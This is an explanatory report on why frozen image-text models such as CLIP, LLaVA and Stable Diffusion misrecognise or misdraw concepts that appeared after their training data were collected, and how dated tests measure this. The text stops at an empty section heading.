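# How pretrained multimodal models fail on concepts that appear after training, and how to detect and repair the failure

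## What a frozen multimodal model knows, and what counts as a new concept

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that handles more than one kind of data. The models covered here link images with text. They name what a picture shows, answer questions about it, or draw a picture from a description. They learn to do this from very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, and every such collection ends at some date. After that date, a company launches a phone, a virus brings a new kind of test kit into pharmacies, or a cartoon character becomes a political emblem. When a user shows the new thing to a model trained before these events, or asks for a picture of it, the model still produces an output, but it may give the name or appearance of something older.

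In this report, a *new concept* is a thing, person, event, style or word that first appeared, or took on its current look or meaning, after the developers collected the model's training data.

### Three kinds of model

A contrastive model learns to map matching images and texts to similar vectors. The standard example is OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector called an embedding. In training, the model computes the similarity of every image to every caption in a batch of N image-caption pairs. *Generative Models* (2026) describes each row of the resulting N-by-N table as a multiple-choice question (which caption belongs to this image?) and each column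 as the same question in reverse. Training raises the N matching entries and lowers the others, and the only supervision is the record of which caption came with which image. Newer encoders such as SigLIP replace the choice among N captions with a separate yes-or-no score for each pair, which makes training easier to scale, according to *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026). People use contrastive models to search image collections by text, classify images, and build larger systems.

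A multimodal language model, such as Gemini or one of the LLaVA series, takes images and text as input and answers in text. *VKnowU* (2025) describes the usual way to build one. Developers connect an image encoder, such as CLIP or SigLIP, to a language model through a small alignment module that maps image features into the language model's embedding space. They then fine-tune the combined model on image-text pairs, and some add reinforcement learning. The model therefore depends on data from different dates: the captioned images used to train the encoder, the text used to train the language model, and the image-text pairs used for fine-tuning.

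An image generator makes a picture from a text prompt, sometimes with reference images. Stable Diffusion, a well-known example, learns to remove random noise added to captioned images, using the captions as a guide. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) points out that Stable Diffusion's training set, LAION-2B, is a static web collection like CLIP's. The model still generates a picture when a prompt names something missing from that collection, because the procedure always produces one.

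### Frozen weights and the knowledge cutoff

A frozen model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay unchanged while it is in use. Users can still put new information in the prompt or connect the model to a search engine, but this changes only the input. One reason developers do not retrain every month is the amount of computation required. Training one large CLIP-type model took about a month on 400 graphics processors, according to Garg and colleagues.

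The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. Developers often publish a single date, but measurements suggest that this is too simple. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia pages and looked for the month whose text a language model predicted best, which they call the effective cutoff. The RedPajama models were trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but they predicted the 2019 versions best. New web crawls contain a lot of old text, and deduplication software misses many near-copies.

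*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) later found that some models have more than one cutoff. It tested a range of language models on 1,713 questions about news events and looked for sudden drops in their scores. Claude Sonnet 4, which has a declared cutoff of January 2025, showed drops at February 2023 and December 2024. Asking a model for its own cutoff appears to be unreliable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, but its declared cutoff was July 2024 and its measured cutoff was September 2023.

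A model's knowledge can also decline gradually over several months. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on financial facts sorted by the month in which each became public. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall for facts from October 2025 and reached its low level only for those from June 2026, the vendor's stated cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol also reached its low level for facts from June 2026, four months after its official cutoff. Google states a cutoff of March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but January 2025 for some domains.

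All three studies used text only. A multimodal language model with an older image encoder could well have an earlier cutoff for images than for text, and you couldn't tell from any published date. The model may therefore fail on a product launched in the last months before its stated cutoff, much as it may on one launched afterward.

### How a contrastive model picks a label

Zero-shot classification means labelling an image by comparing it with the names of classes, without training examples of those classes. The user writes a list of labels, usually in a template such as "a photo of a zebra", and the text encoder turns each into an embedding. The probability of label *y* for image *x* is then

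$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(x, t_y)/T)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(x, t_k)/T)}$$

where *t_y* is the embedding of the text for label *y*, cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and the sum runs over all labels on the list. The temperature *T* sets how sharply the rule favours the best match. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) writes the same rule with the similarities multiplied by 100, which amounts to *T* = 0.01. That factor of 100 is the upper limit that Radford and colleagues set on the scale CLIP learns.

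Suppose a company releases a household robot after CLIP's training, and a user gives CLIP a photo of it with two labels, "vacuum cleaner" and "suitcase", both of which are wrong. The photo has similarity 0.24 to the first label and 0.20 to the second. CLIP divides these by 0.01 to get 24 and 20, so it assigns "vacuum cleaner" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%.

The similarities affect the result only through their difference. If they had been 0.14 and 0.10, a much worse fit for both labels, the answer would still be 98%. The result also depends on the temperature. With *T* = 1, the same photo would get 51% against 49%. A third wrong label with similarity 0.23 would bring "vacuum cleaner" down to 72%, so the percentage also depends on which wrong labels the user listed. The percentage doesn't measure whether any label fits. SigLIP's pairwise scores need not add up to one and could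 in principle all be low, but a program that takes the highest-scoring label will still return a label.

A multimodal language model applies a similar formula to its vocabulary each time it picks the next word piece. One useful difference is that it can always answer "I don't know."

### Four cases that look alike

A concept can be new to a model because it did not exist when the model was trained. Garg and colleagues dated 12.7 billion image-text pairs from 2014 to 2022 by when they first appeared in a public web archive. Pictures related to COVID-19 appear only in the later years, and OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, do worse on such pictures than newer models.

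**A known thing can change in appearance.** Most everyday categories change little over time, but a few, such as cars, change quickly. In the same study, OpenAI's models trailed newer ones by about 4% on motor vehicles, compared with about 1% on average across all the classes of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

**An old thing with a new name or meaning.** Twitter changed its name to X in 2023. Pepe the Frog, a comic character from 2005, became a far-right emblem about a decade later, though many people still use it innocently. The frog looks the same as before, so the picture alone doesn't show the change. Garg and colleagues noticed a milder version in the class "mask", where surgical masks, which already existed, replaced masquerade masks as the usual meaning of the word. *MMKU-Bench* (2026) distinguishes outdated information from gaps in knowledge. Cases of this kind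 mostly count as outdated information, because the model has an answer that used to be correct.

A concept can be rare in the training data without being new. A regional dish or an obsolete laboratory instrument may be centuries old and still appear in only a handful of captions. *Adapting Multi-modal Large Language Model to Concept Drift From Pre-training Onwards* (Yang, Lu and Yu, 2024) distinguishes rare classes ("tailed drift") from unseen ones ("OOD drift") but finds that the two interact. When the training data were unbalanced, images of unseen categories landed closer to the common classes than to the rare ones. The model is therefore more likely to give a new object a common name than an obscure one.

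Rare concepts and new ones may need different remedies. A newer model helps with a new product if people have photographed and captioned it widely in the meantime, but it may not help with a rare regional dish. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from tests of 37 contrastive models on 560 concept phrases. On the full image set, recognition of concepts affected by the passage of time rose from 30% for models released in 2021 to 54% for those released in 2025, while recognition of the group labelled "cultural blindspots" fell from 78% to 66%. This comparison is only suggestive, because it uses five older and four newer models that differ in many ways besides release date. Across all 37 models, the time-affected concepts were the least recognised of the seven concept groups, at 42.9%.

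In practice, checking dates resolves most doubtful cases. If something already had its present form, name and meaning well before the training cutoff, it is rare or hard rather than new.

### Changed appearance and new classes

Researchers usually sort such changes into two types. In a covariate shift, the images change but the correct label for any given image stays the same. In a semantic shift, new classes appear. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) formally defines covariate shift as P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x) while P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x). It defines semantic shift as the case where the training and test sets share no labels, so every test label has probability zero in training. The semantic-shift definition suits a benchmark better than a working system, where new classes appear alongside old ones.

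| Case | What differs from the training data | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Thing that did not exist | The images and the set of correct labels | Semantic |
| Known thing, new look | The images | Covariate |
| Old thing, new name or meaning | The correct label for the same image | Neither |
| Rare thing | Possibly only how often it turns up | Covariate, if its frequency changes |

Neither term covers the renamed or reinterpreted thing, because P(y|x) changes while the picture stays the same. The broader term *concept drift* does cover it. Yang and colleagues define concept drift as any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

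The type of shift also depends on how fine the labels are. A car model launched this year is a covariate shift for a system that sorts traffic into cars, buses and bicycles, but a semantic shift for one that identifies makes and models. *ClusterMine* (2025) describes an ideal detector as one that reacts to semantic shift and ignores covariate shift. By that standard, the traffic system should still report "car", while the system that identifies makes and models should decline to name one.

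### Out-of-distribution with respect to what?

"Out-of-distribution", or OOD, has two common senses in this literature, and papers do not always announce which one they use.

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) can mean outside the task's label list or outside the pretraining data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines OOD detection with CLIP as finding images that belong to none of the classes the user has named, and stresses that this has nothing to do with what CLIP saw in pretraining. *Multi-Agent Cooperative Learning for Robust Vision-Language Alignment under OOD Concepts* (2026), for example, instead uses the term for concepts absent from the pretraining data.

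The two senses of "new" can disagree in either direction. A zebra is outside the label list of a cat and dog breed classifier, even though CLIP's training data includes many zebras. The household robot is on the list once its owner adds its name, but it is still unfamiliar to the model. A detector built for the list-based sense should therefore accept the robot, even though the model has learned the least about it.

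Results from Luo and colleagues show how much the comparison depends on the reference dataset. They compared CLIP's confidence on their benchmark images with its confidence on three ordinary datasets. They measured the separation by AUROC, the chance that a random image from the ordinary dataset gets higher confidence than a random benchmark image (0.5 is a coin toss). The AUROC was 0.83 against a dataset of pets, 0.74 against the general-object set STL-10, and only 0.40 against the small pictures of CIFAR-100. The benchmark images and their mean confidence were the same in all three comparisons.

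They propose dropping the label list and testing whether a given model recognises a given image-concept pair. A pair counts as recognised if the similarity between the image and the concept is above a threshold that about 95% of ordinary background images fall below. This test is useful because it doesn't require the training data, which, as Lin and colleagues observe, is unavailable for most leading models. But a low score doesn't show whether the concept is new, rare, or just hard to see in that photograph.

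### Stand-ins for new concepts

New concepts are hard to study because few exist at any time, a model's exact training cutoff is uncertain, and the next model may already have been trained on them. Much of the evidence therefore comes from substitutes: concepts absent from pretraining (not named in the training captions, whether or not they are recent), rare concepts, and concepts that researchers have withheld or invented.

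One way to control which concepts are new to a model is to withhold them from part of its training data. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes models trained with certain concepts, such as zebras, left out of the paired data that join the image encoder to the language model. Both halves could already recognise zebras separately, so the experiment is informative about the join. But this also makes the zebra unlike a product launched last month, which neither half has been trained on. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem in *Would you still call this Dax?* by building 90 visual concepts from scratch, in 19,176 images, so that no earlier exposure could help. An invented object, however, lacks the press photographs, rivals and closely similar earlier version that a new product may have.

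Rare categories are the weakest substitute for new concepts. Lin and colleagues argue that collecting extremely rare or unseen categories does not guarantee a true semantic shift and may introduce uncontrolled biases. An obscure object can appear in the training images under another name or with no name, and a good test score would then reflect recall rather than an ability to handle new concepts.

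Tests on rare objects can also understate how badly a model fails on new concepts. A model may confidently give a new phone the name of its popular predecessor because the two look alike, a mistake that a test on an obscure beetle with no familiar lookalike would miss. New concepts can also spread quickly. Test kits and surgical masks went from unusual to common within months, so a failure rate measured on obscure objects is a poor guide to how many users will encounter the failure.

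## Why the model fails: images, names and the link between them

A contrastive model can fail on a new concept in three ways. The image encoder may give photos of it vectors that resemble those of something else. The text encoder may turn its name into a useless vector. Or both vectors may be reasonable but far apart, because nothing in training brought them together. Researchers have tested these parts separately, and most of the failures seem to come from how the model encodes the name and links it to the images. The image encoder often works reasonably well even on things that no training caption named.

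### Concepts that no caption named

In *Reproducible Vision-Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre-Training*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP whose training captions anyone can search. Their main model was trained on LAION-400M, about 400 million captioned web images. They built a benchmark, LAION-Beyond, that covers nine domains. It has 106,052 images of 674 concepts whose names do not appear in those captions, and 51,330 images of 324 concepts whose names do.

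According to the paper's supplement, Chen and colleagues took their plant, insect and other animal concepts from the nature-observation site iNaturalist and checked both the common and the scientific name of each species. They took Pokémon from the official list and asked GPT-4 to suggest foods, clothes, landmarks, buildings and folk art. They counted a name as absent if its lower-case form did not occur in the list of words and phrases from the LAION-400M captions.

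The first test used the image encoder alone. An algorithm grouped the image embeddings without labels. Clustering accuracy, which measures how well the groups matched the true classes, averaged 63.1% for absent concepts and 68.2% for present ones, and in six of the nine domains the two differed by 3 points or less. The second test gave the model the class names and ran ordinary zero-shot classification. Accuracy was 18.7% for absent concepts and 53.4% for present ones.

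| Domain | Classes (absent / present) | Clustering accuracy, % (absent / present) | Zero-shot accuracy, % (absent / present) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 92 / 42 | 37.3 / 40.3 | 19.7 / 41.7 |
| Architecture | 50 / 23 | 81.1 / 91.0 | 22.5 / 48.6 |
| Attire | 53 / 28 | 68.9 / 82.1 | 16.2 / 64.6 |
| Folk art | 59 / 27 | 76.6 / 78.0 | 27.1 / 49.7 |
| Food | 53 / 27 | 80.7 / 81.7 | 8.9 / 56.9 |
| Insects and spiders | 106 / 52 | 48.3 / 50.4 | 16.9 / 33.3 |
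| Landmarks | 59 / 30 | 86.4 / 93.0 | 25.7 / 93.4 |
| Plants and fungi | 113 / 56 | 53.2 / 55.7 | 15.7 / 33.7 |
| Pokémon | 89 / 39 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 15.5 / 58.6 |

The model chose among only the absent names for absent concepts and only the present names for present ones, and the absent lists are about twice as long. This difference in length explains part of the gap in zero-shot accuracy, but probably only a small part. On food, for instance, the image embeddings clustered almost equally well in both groups, while zero-shot accuracy differed by 48 points.

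A bigger problem is that many of the "absent" concepts are famous things named in languages other than English. The food list includes panna cotta in Japanese and paella in Russian, and the landmark list includes the Burj Khalifa in Arabic script. Chen and colleagues say they checked English names too, but it is hard to believe that 400 million mostly English captions never mention paella. The image encoder had very likely learned from photos of these things, which would explain why it groups them well. For these concepts, the test mostly shows that a model trained on English captions can't read Japanese or Russian.

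The Pokémon list is a much better test. About 70 of the 89 absent creatures first appeared in the 2022 games *Scarlet* and *Violet*, after the release of LAION-400M, so they are new concepts in the strict sense. The present creatures all come from games of 2010 or earlier. The absent creatures clustered slightly better than the present ones (35.8% against 34.1%), but zero-shot accuracy was 15.5% for the absent creatures and 58.6% for the present ones. The image encoder therefore separated the absent creatures about as well as the present ones, but the model usually failed to match them to their names.

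This makes sense because contrastive training, which matches 400 million pictures with their captions, requires the encoder to represent shapes, colours, textures and parts. A new creature is mostly a new combination of these. However, accuracy of around 35% isn't high for either group, and the encoder can also do badly on familiar concepts if the pictures are unusual. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that CLIP reached only 88% on handwritten digits, less than a simple classifier working on raw pixels.

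### How an unseen name becomes a wrong vector

A text encoder accepts words that weren't in its training data. For example, an encoder trained before 2022 would accept the label "Quaquaval", the name of a blue, bird-like Pokémon introduced that year. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026), which applies CLIP to machine faults, describes the steps a text encoder follows.

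1. The tokenizer splits the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. "Quaquaval" might become "qua", "qua" and "val", though the exact split depends on the tokenizer.
2. The encoder looks up a stored embedding for each piece. Training shaped these embeddings through other words that contain the same pieces, perhaps surnames and brand names.
3. Several attention layers mix the embeddings of the pieces with each other and with the rest of the prompt.
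4. The encoder outputs the vector at the end-of-text marker as the embedding of the whole label.

The text encoder turns an unfamiliar name into an ordinary vector that has a cosine similarity to every photo, and no step marks the name as unknown. Suppose a photo of Quaquaval has a similarity of 0.21 to the label "Quaquaval" and 0.26 to "peacock". With only these two labels and CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, the model gives "peacock" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 99%. It chooses the wrong label even though the correct one is available, because training tied "peacock" to pictures with blue feathers.

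How wrong the vector is depends on the kind of name. A coined name like "Quaquaval" contains almost no information the encoder can use. Many of the absent species in LAION-Beyond have names made of common words, such as "Texas Blind Snake" and "Yellow Garden Slug". Their vectors should land near those of snakes and slugs, though not necessarily near the right species. The worst case in practice is probably a new phone whose name differs from last year's only by a number. The two names share nearly all their word pieces, so their vectors are likely to be very close.

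A short calculation shows why this matters. For any two labels on the list,

$$\log P(y_1 \mid x) - \log P(y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\cos(x, t_1) - \cos(x, t_2)}{T}$$

If the two text vectors have length one and lie a distance *d* apart, the right-hand side can't exceed *d/T* in size for any image. When *d* is much smaller than *T*, no photo can separate the two labels, however good the image encoder is. Chen and colleagues use a version of this argument (without the temperature) to show that an untrained name embedding can be indistinguishable from a known one. They prove this by choosing an embedding with this property, which shows that the problem is possible but not how often it affects real names.

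There is also direct evidence that the name causes the failure. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Parashar, Lin and colleagues replaced the names of rare concepts with whichever synonym appeared most often in the training captions. Recognition improved with the same photos and model. The same substitution also made pictures from the image generators SD-XL and DALL-E 3 more accurate. In LAION-Beyond, training only the embeddings of the absent names on four photos per class, with both encoders frozen, raised accuracy from 18.7% to 77.7%.

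Adding a hint to the prompt doesn't seem to be enough. Chen and colleagues also tried templates such as "a photo of Quaquaval, a type of pokemon", and the low scores above are the better of the results with and without them. This is probably because every label gets the same hint, which may move all the labels toward pictures of Pokémon but does little to distinguish one Pokémon from another.

### Does a larger training set help?

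Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with two larger sets, LAION-2B (about 2.3 billion pairs) and LAION-5B (about 5.8 billion). Each time, they kept only the concepts still absent from the larger set. With LAION-2B, absent and present concepts scored about the same, but a gap appeared after adjusting for the number of classes. With LAION-5B, the result reversed, and absent concepts scored clearly higher with or without the adjustment. They conclude that more training data is not guaranteed to fix the failure as long as the concept is absent.

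These results only weakly support that conclusion. The adjustment multiplies each group's accuracy by its share of all the classes. If both groups score 40% and there are 100 absent and 300 present classes, the adjusted scores are 10% and 30%. The formula would produce a gap like the one at 2B whenever the two groups score the same and the absent one has fewer classes, so the gap isn't evidence that the link between images and names got worse.

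The reversal at 5B is even harder to reconcile with the claim. Absence from the captions can't plausibly help a model recognise a concept, so the two groups probably differed in some other way. In the LAION-5B results, only four domains still have absent concepts: animals, insects and spiders, plants and fungi, and Pokémon. The other five are the domains with many names in other languages. Cherti (2023) notes in *Reproducible Scaling Laws* that LAION-2B is a subset of the multilingual LAION-5B, and the additional captions presumably include some that name paella in Russian.

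In the four remaining domains, accuracy on absent concepts was higher than in the 400M version:

| Domain | LAION-400M version, % | LAION-5B version, % |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 19.7 | 25.9 |
| Insects and spiders | 16.9 | 32.2 |
| Plants and fungi | 15.7 | 34.3 |
| Pokémon | 15.5 | 21.7 |

This comparison can't settle whether scale helps. The numbers suggest that it does, but the lists of absent names also got shorter, which makes the task easier, and the text of the paper doesn't report by how much.

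A chart in the supplement is better evidence for the paper's explanation. It compares six CLIP-type models of different sizes on the Pokémon images, and zero-shot accuracy barely improves with a larger model or training set. Most of these Pokémon are newer than all the LAION collections. For new concepts, the date of the data therefore matters more than the amount, because a larger collection can cover older things that a smaller one missed, such as an obscure moth, but not names coined after it was collected.

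### When both halves recognise the concept

Another weak point in a multimodal language model is the alignment module, or adapter, that connects its image and language components. The zebra experiment in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (October 2026) isolates this module. The researchers first built small models by joining an image classifier to the language model GPT-2. They froze both and trained only the adapter between them, using captioned photos. They left out every photo that appeared to show a zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella or toothbrush, or whose caption named one.

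They then did the same with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much larger model, and added ten more concepts, such as the violin and the volcano. LLaVA normally uses CLIP as its image encoder, but CLIP has already learned from captions, so they replaced it with an encoder trained only to classify images.

The image encoder and the language model each recognised the withheld concepts on their own. The image encoders accurately classified images into 1,000 classes, which included all of the withheld concepts. After training, the language model inside LLaVA could still answer "What is a zebra?" and name the animal from a description of it as horse-like with black and white stripes.

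The combined models mostly failed. The small captioning model named the withheld concept in 1.2% of test photos, compared with 84.0% for the same model trained on all the data. A small retrieval model, which picks the best-matching text for a photo, scored 3.8% against 81.0%, and LLaVA scored 21.5% against 87.3%. LLaVA described one zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe", a pizza as a round pie with a crust, and an umbrella as a colourful kite. Information about the stripes evidently passed through the adapter, and the model then used the closest name it had learned to connect with pictures.

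The paper's explanation is that images and language organise concepts differently. Suppose that, in the image encoder's space, the vector for a zebra equals the vector for a horse plus a vector for stripes:

$$v_{\text{zebra}} = v_{\text{horse}} + v_{\text{stripes}}$$

If the image encoder represents a zebra as the sum of its horse and stripes vectors, a linear adapter that has learned horses and stripes correctly will send a zebra photo to *w*_horse + *w*_stripes in the language model's space. This gives "zebra" only if the language model also represents a zebra as that sum. More generally, the researchers prove that a linear map taking every image vector to the right language vector exists if and only if every linear relation among the image vectors also holds among the language vectors.

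To test whether such relations carry over, they collected pictures for 15,455 word analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text encoders ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, and image encoders less than 45%. This is only indirect evidence about zebras. The analogies include words like "unreasonable" and "swam", which are hard to photograph, so a poor result for images is not very surprising.

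A more flexible adapter didn't solve the problem. The small captioning model still named only 2.0% of the withheld concepts with one nonlinear adapter and 2.2% with another. The effect of scale is less clear. LLaVA did much better than the small models, perhaps because it is larger, but perhaps also because some examples of the withheld concepts had slipped through the filter. In an earlier run, the researchers had filtered "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush", and the roughly 20 leftover pairs made the model recognise toothbrushes much more often. When they filtered images more strictly, accuracy on withheld concepts fell by about half.

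Neither half of the model has learned about a product launched last month. The product may still be easier than a withheld zebra in one respect, because encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP have already learned to connect many images and words. The experiment is probably closest to the case where the language model has read about a product but the training images and captions predate the product. Such a model could describe the product in detail when asked about it by name, and still call it something else in a photo.

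### How accuracy depends on frequency

Before LAION-Beyond, the main evidence came from rare concepts. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests. They counted how many training pairs contained each concept in both the image and the caption, and compared the counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. The results followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale, roughly

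$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

where *n* is the number of matching pairs. Each equal step in accuracy therefore takes ten times as many examples as the last. One worry was that common concepts might do well only because the training set held near-copies of the test images. The trend persisted after the researchers removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the tests, and it also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images.

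They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Parashar and colleagues found a similar pattern in the same year with a more careful count. They used one language model to list synonyms of each name and another to discard captions that used the word in a different sense. CLIP's accuracy is 60–80% on ImageNet overall, but less than 10% on some rare classes, such as the night snake.

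Later work has shown that frequency only partly explains the failure. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) examines which concepts appear together in captions. For each pair, Qu and Xie computed the pointwise mutual information, log[*p*(*a*,*b*) / (*p*(*a*)*p*(*b*))], which is high when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. They then generated images of 200,000 pairs. CLIP was 14 points more accurate on the most strongly associated 5% of pairs than on the least associated 5%. The gap shrank only from 14.8 to 13.4 points in a model several times larger. LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image features, showed the same tendency when answering questions about photos.

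Pasting a small picture of an unrelated object into an ordinary photo also lowered CLIP's accuracy on the main object, by up to 10 points. A new product never appeared alongside other objects in the training data, so it might similarly make a model worse at recognising the familiar things around it. Qu and Xie didn't test this, because they used only words that were common in the captions.

The relation between how often a concept appears in training data and how accurately the model recognizes it is also less regular than it first seemed. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) plotted it again for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, in 25 groups of 40, and some groups did not fit the line, including some of the most frequent. Developers can also change the relation. In the same paper, showing the model rare concepts more often during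 training improved accuracy on them, with half as many training samples and almost no loss of accuracy on common concepts.

This line can't be used to predict accuracy for a concept with no examples, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and accuracy can't go below 0%. Some people avoid this problem by adding a small constant to every count, but the predicted accuracy then depends on the constant. Suppose accuracy is 20% at one example and rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in examples. For a concept with no examples, adding 1 to the count gives 20%, adding 0.1 gives 10%, and adding 0.01 gives 0%. The data provide no reason to choose one constant over another. Udandarao and colleagues left concepts with a count of zero out of their plot of concept frequencies.

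Even a few examples of a concept train the model to match its name with its pictures, and more examples strengthen that match. A concept with no examples gets no such training, so accuracy on it depends on what its name resembles and which other labels are on the list. The absent concepts in LAION-Beyond all have zero training examples, yet accuracy ranged from 8.9% for food to 27.1% for folk art. Random guessing would give 1–2%. The 20 stray toothbrush pairs suggest that the first few examples may also matter a lot.

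Even a caption count of zero can be misleading, because captions leave out much of what pictures show. According to *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025), the average colour name appears in about 2% of LAION-400M captions, though nearly every photo contains colour. An old object that no caption names may still be in thousands of training photos, while a phone that didn't exist yet is in none. Both would be plotted at zero on the graph, but there is little reason to expect the model to be equally accurate on them.

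### Why image generators do not decline

Image generators have the same trouble with names, since they also rely on a text encoder that splits an unknown word into familiar pieces. But a generator such as Stable Diffusion can only return a picture, so it can't output "I don't know" or similarity scores for a developer to inspect.

This follows from the training objective. The model predicts the added noise ε from the noisy picture *x_t*, the step number *t* and the encoded caption *c*, and training minimises the squared error

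$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

Every caption in the training data comes with a real picture, so no example teaches the model to respond to a caption by producing nothing. The model also has no output that means "unknown". *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point and adds that generators have no procedure for getting the knowledge they lack. In its example, a generator asked for the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo produces a polished picture of a mascot that doesn't exist.

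The quality of a generated picture doesn't show whether it depicts the right thing, so someone who has never seen the subject might not notice a mistake. A generator learns lighting, texture and composition from its whole training set, so it can draw an invented mascot as well as a real one. The same problem occurs with rare concepts. When Udandarao and colleagues prompted three Stable Diffusion models with some of their rarest concepts, the models drew the wrong bird for a chuck-will's-widow and didn't seem to recognise an ocarina.

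In a product built around a generator, a language model can still read the request first and refuse it, ask the user or look the thing up. But that language model may lack information about what the generator can draw. Wang and colleagues also found that the open generators they tested treat everything in their input as authoritative, so they would still use a reference picture that was wrong.

These failures are also hard to spot in a log of requests. Wang and colleagues collected 31,537 entities, including people, characters and objects, from real users' requests, and 93% appeared in only one prompt. An operator who reviews a sample of outputs may therefore never see the same mistake twice, and would need to know what each entity looks like to notice a mistake at all.

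## Testing image recognition on later data

The most direct way to measure how well a frozen model recognises things that appeared after its training is to test it on images sorted by date. Standard tests are poorly suited to this because their contents are often older than the model. For example, the ImageNet classes all existed long before CLIP.

### Building a dated test

A dated test starts with image-caption pairs that have timestamps. Garg and colleagues made three such collections by adding dates to existing datasets. The largest, TiC-DataComp, has 12.7 billion pairs from the web, dated by the monthly snapshots of the web archive they came from. TiC-YFCC uses the upload dates of Flickr photos up to 2014, and TiC-RedCaps uses the dates of Reddit posts from 2011 to 2020. The tester then splits the pairs by period and keeps some from each period out of training.

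The snapshot date is only an estimate of when a picture went online. Garg and colleagues looked up the true upload dates of 10,000 Flickr images in the archive and found that they clearly correlated with the snapshot dates. A bigger problem is that a photo uploaded in 2022 can show a car from 1965. *A Matter of Time* (2025) instead dates objects by when they first appeared. That date is the right one for new products, but the picture's date matters more for a known thing whose look has changed.

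The test also needs a task, such as TiC-DataComp's retrieval or classification task. In the retrieval task, the tester draws 4,000 image-caption pairs from one year. The model has to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption, and its score is the share of first choices that are correct. In the classification task, the model sorts dated images into the ImageNet classes. Garg and colleagues chose images whose captions named exactly one class and were close in meaning to that class's definition.

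They avoided using CLIP to clean the test data. CLIP is commonly used to remove bad captions, but an old model may give an image of a new concept and its correct caption a low similarity score, so the cleaning could remove the pairs the test needs. Garg and colleagues show a similar effect in training data, where "Bestpool", a filter that uses CLIP scores and ImageNet images, kept a larger share of the pairs from 2014–2015 than from 2021–2022. At their largest scale, models trained on Bestpool data did 6% better on standard tests than models trained on lightly filtered data, but over 5% worse on dated retrieval.

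### Reading a matrix of model dates and test dates

If several models with different training dates are available, the results form a matrix. Each row is a model, each column is a test period, and the entry *M_ij* is the score of the model trained on data through period *i* when tested on period *j*. Here is an invented example, in per cent:

| Model trained through | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2024 |
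|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 70 | 62 | 52 |
| 2022 | 71 | 72 | 60 |
| 2024 | 69 | 73 | 68 |

The diagonal gives each model's score on the last period it trained on. Entries to the right of the diagonal are scores on the future, and entries to the left are scores on the past. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, summarise the loss on future data as

$$\text{decay} = \operatorname{mean}_i M_{ii} - \operatorname{mean}_{j>i} M_{ij}$$

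In the example, the diagonal entries average 70 and the future entries average 58, a decay of 12 points. The past entries average 71, so the newer models have not forgotten older data.

A single row can mislead, because some periods are harder than others. The 2020 model scores 18 points lower on the 2024 test than on the 2020 test. The 2024 model, which trained on both periods, also scores lower on the 2024 test, by 1 point. About 17 of the 18 points are therefore due to the older model's age, and the other point to harder pictures. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), a text-only successor to TiC-CLIP, builds this correction into its scores by measuring every model against a reference model trained on all the months.

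An average over all future entries also gives older models more weight and mixes short gaps with long ones. In the example, two of the three future entries belong to the 2020 model, and one of those tests it on data from four years later. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) avoids this by averaging over a fixed number of later periods, and it also reports the worst score within that range. One period ahead, the example models score 62 and 60, against 70 and 72 on their own periods, so the average loss is 10 points. This is the relevant figure for an operator who replaces the model every two years.

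Most operators have one frozen model, so they have only one row of results. They need at least one newer model for comparison to tell whether lower accuracy on later pictures means the model is outdated or the pictures are harder.

### What TiC-CLIP found

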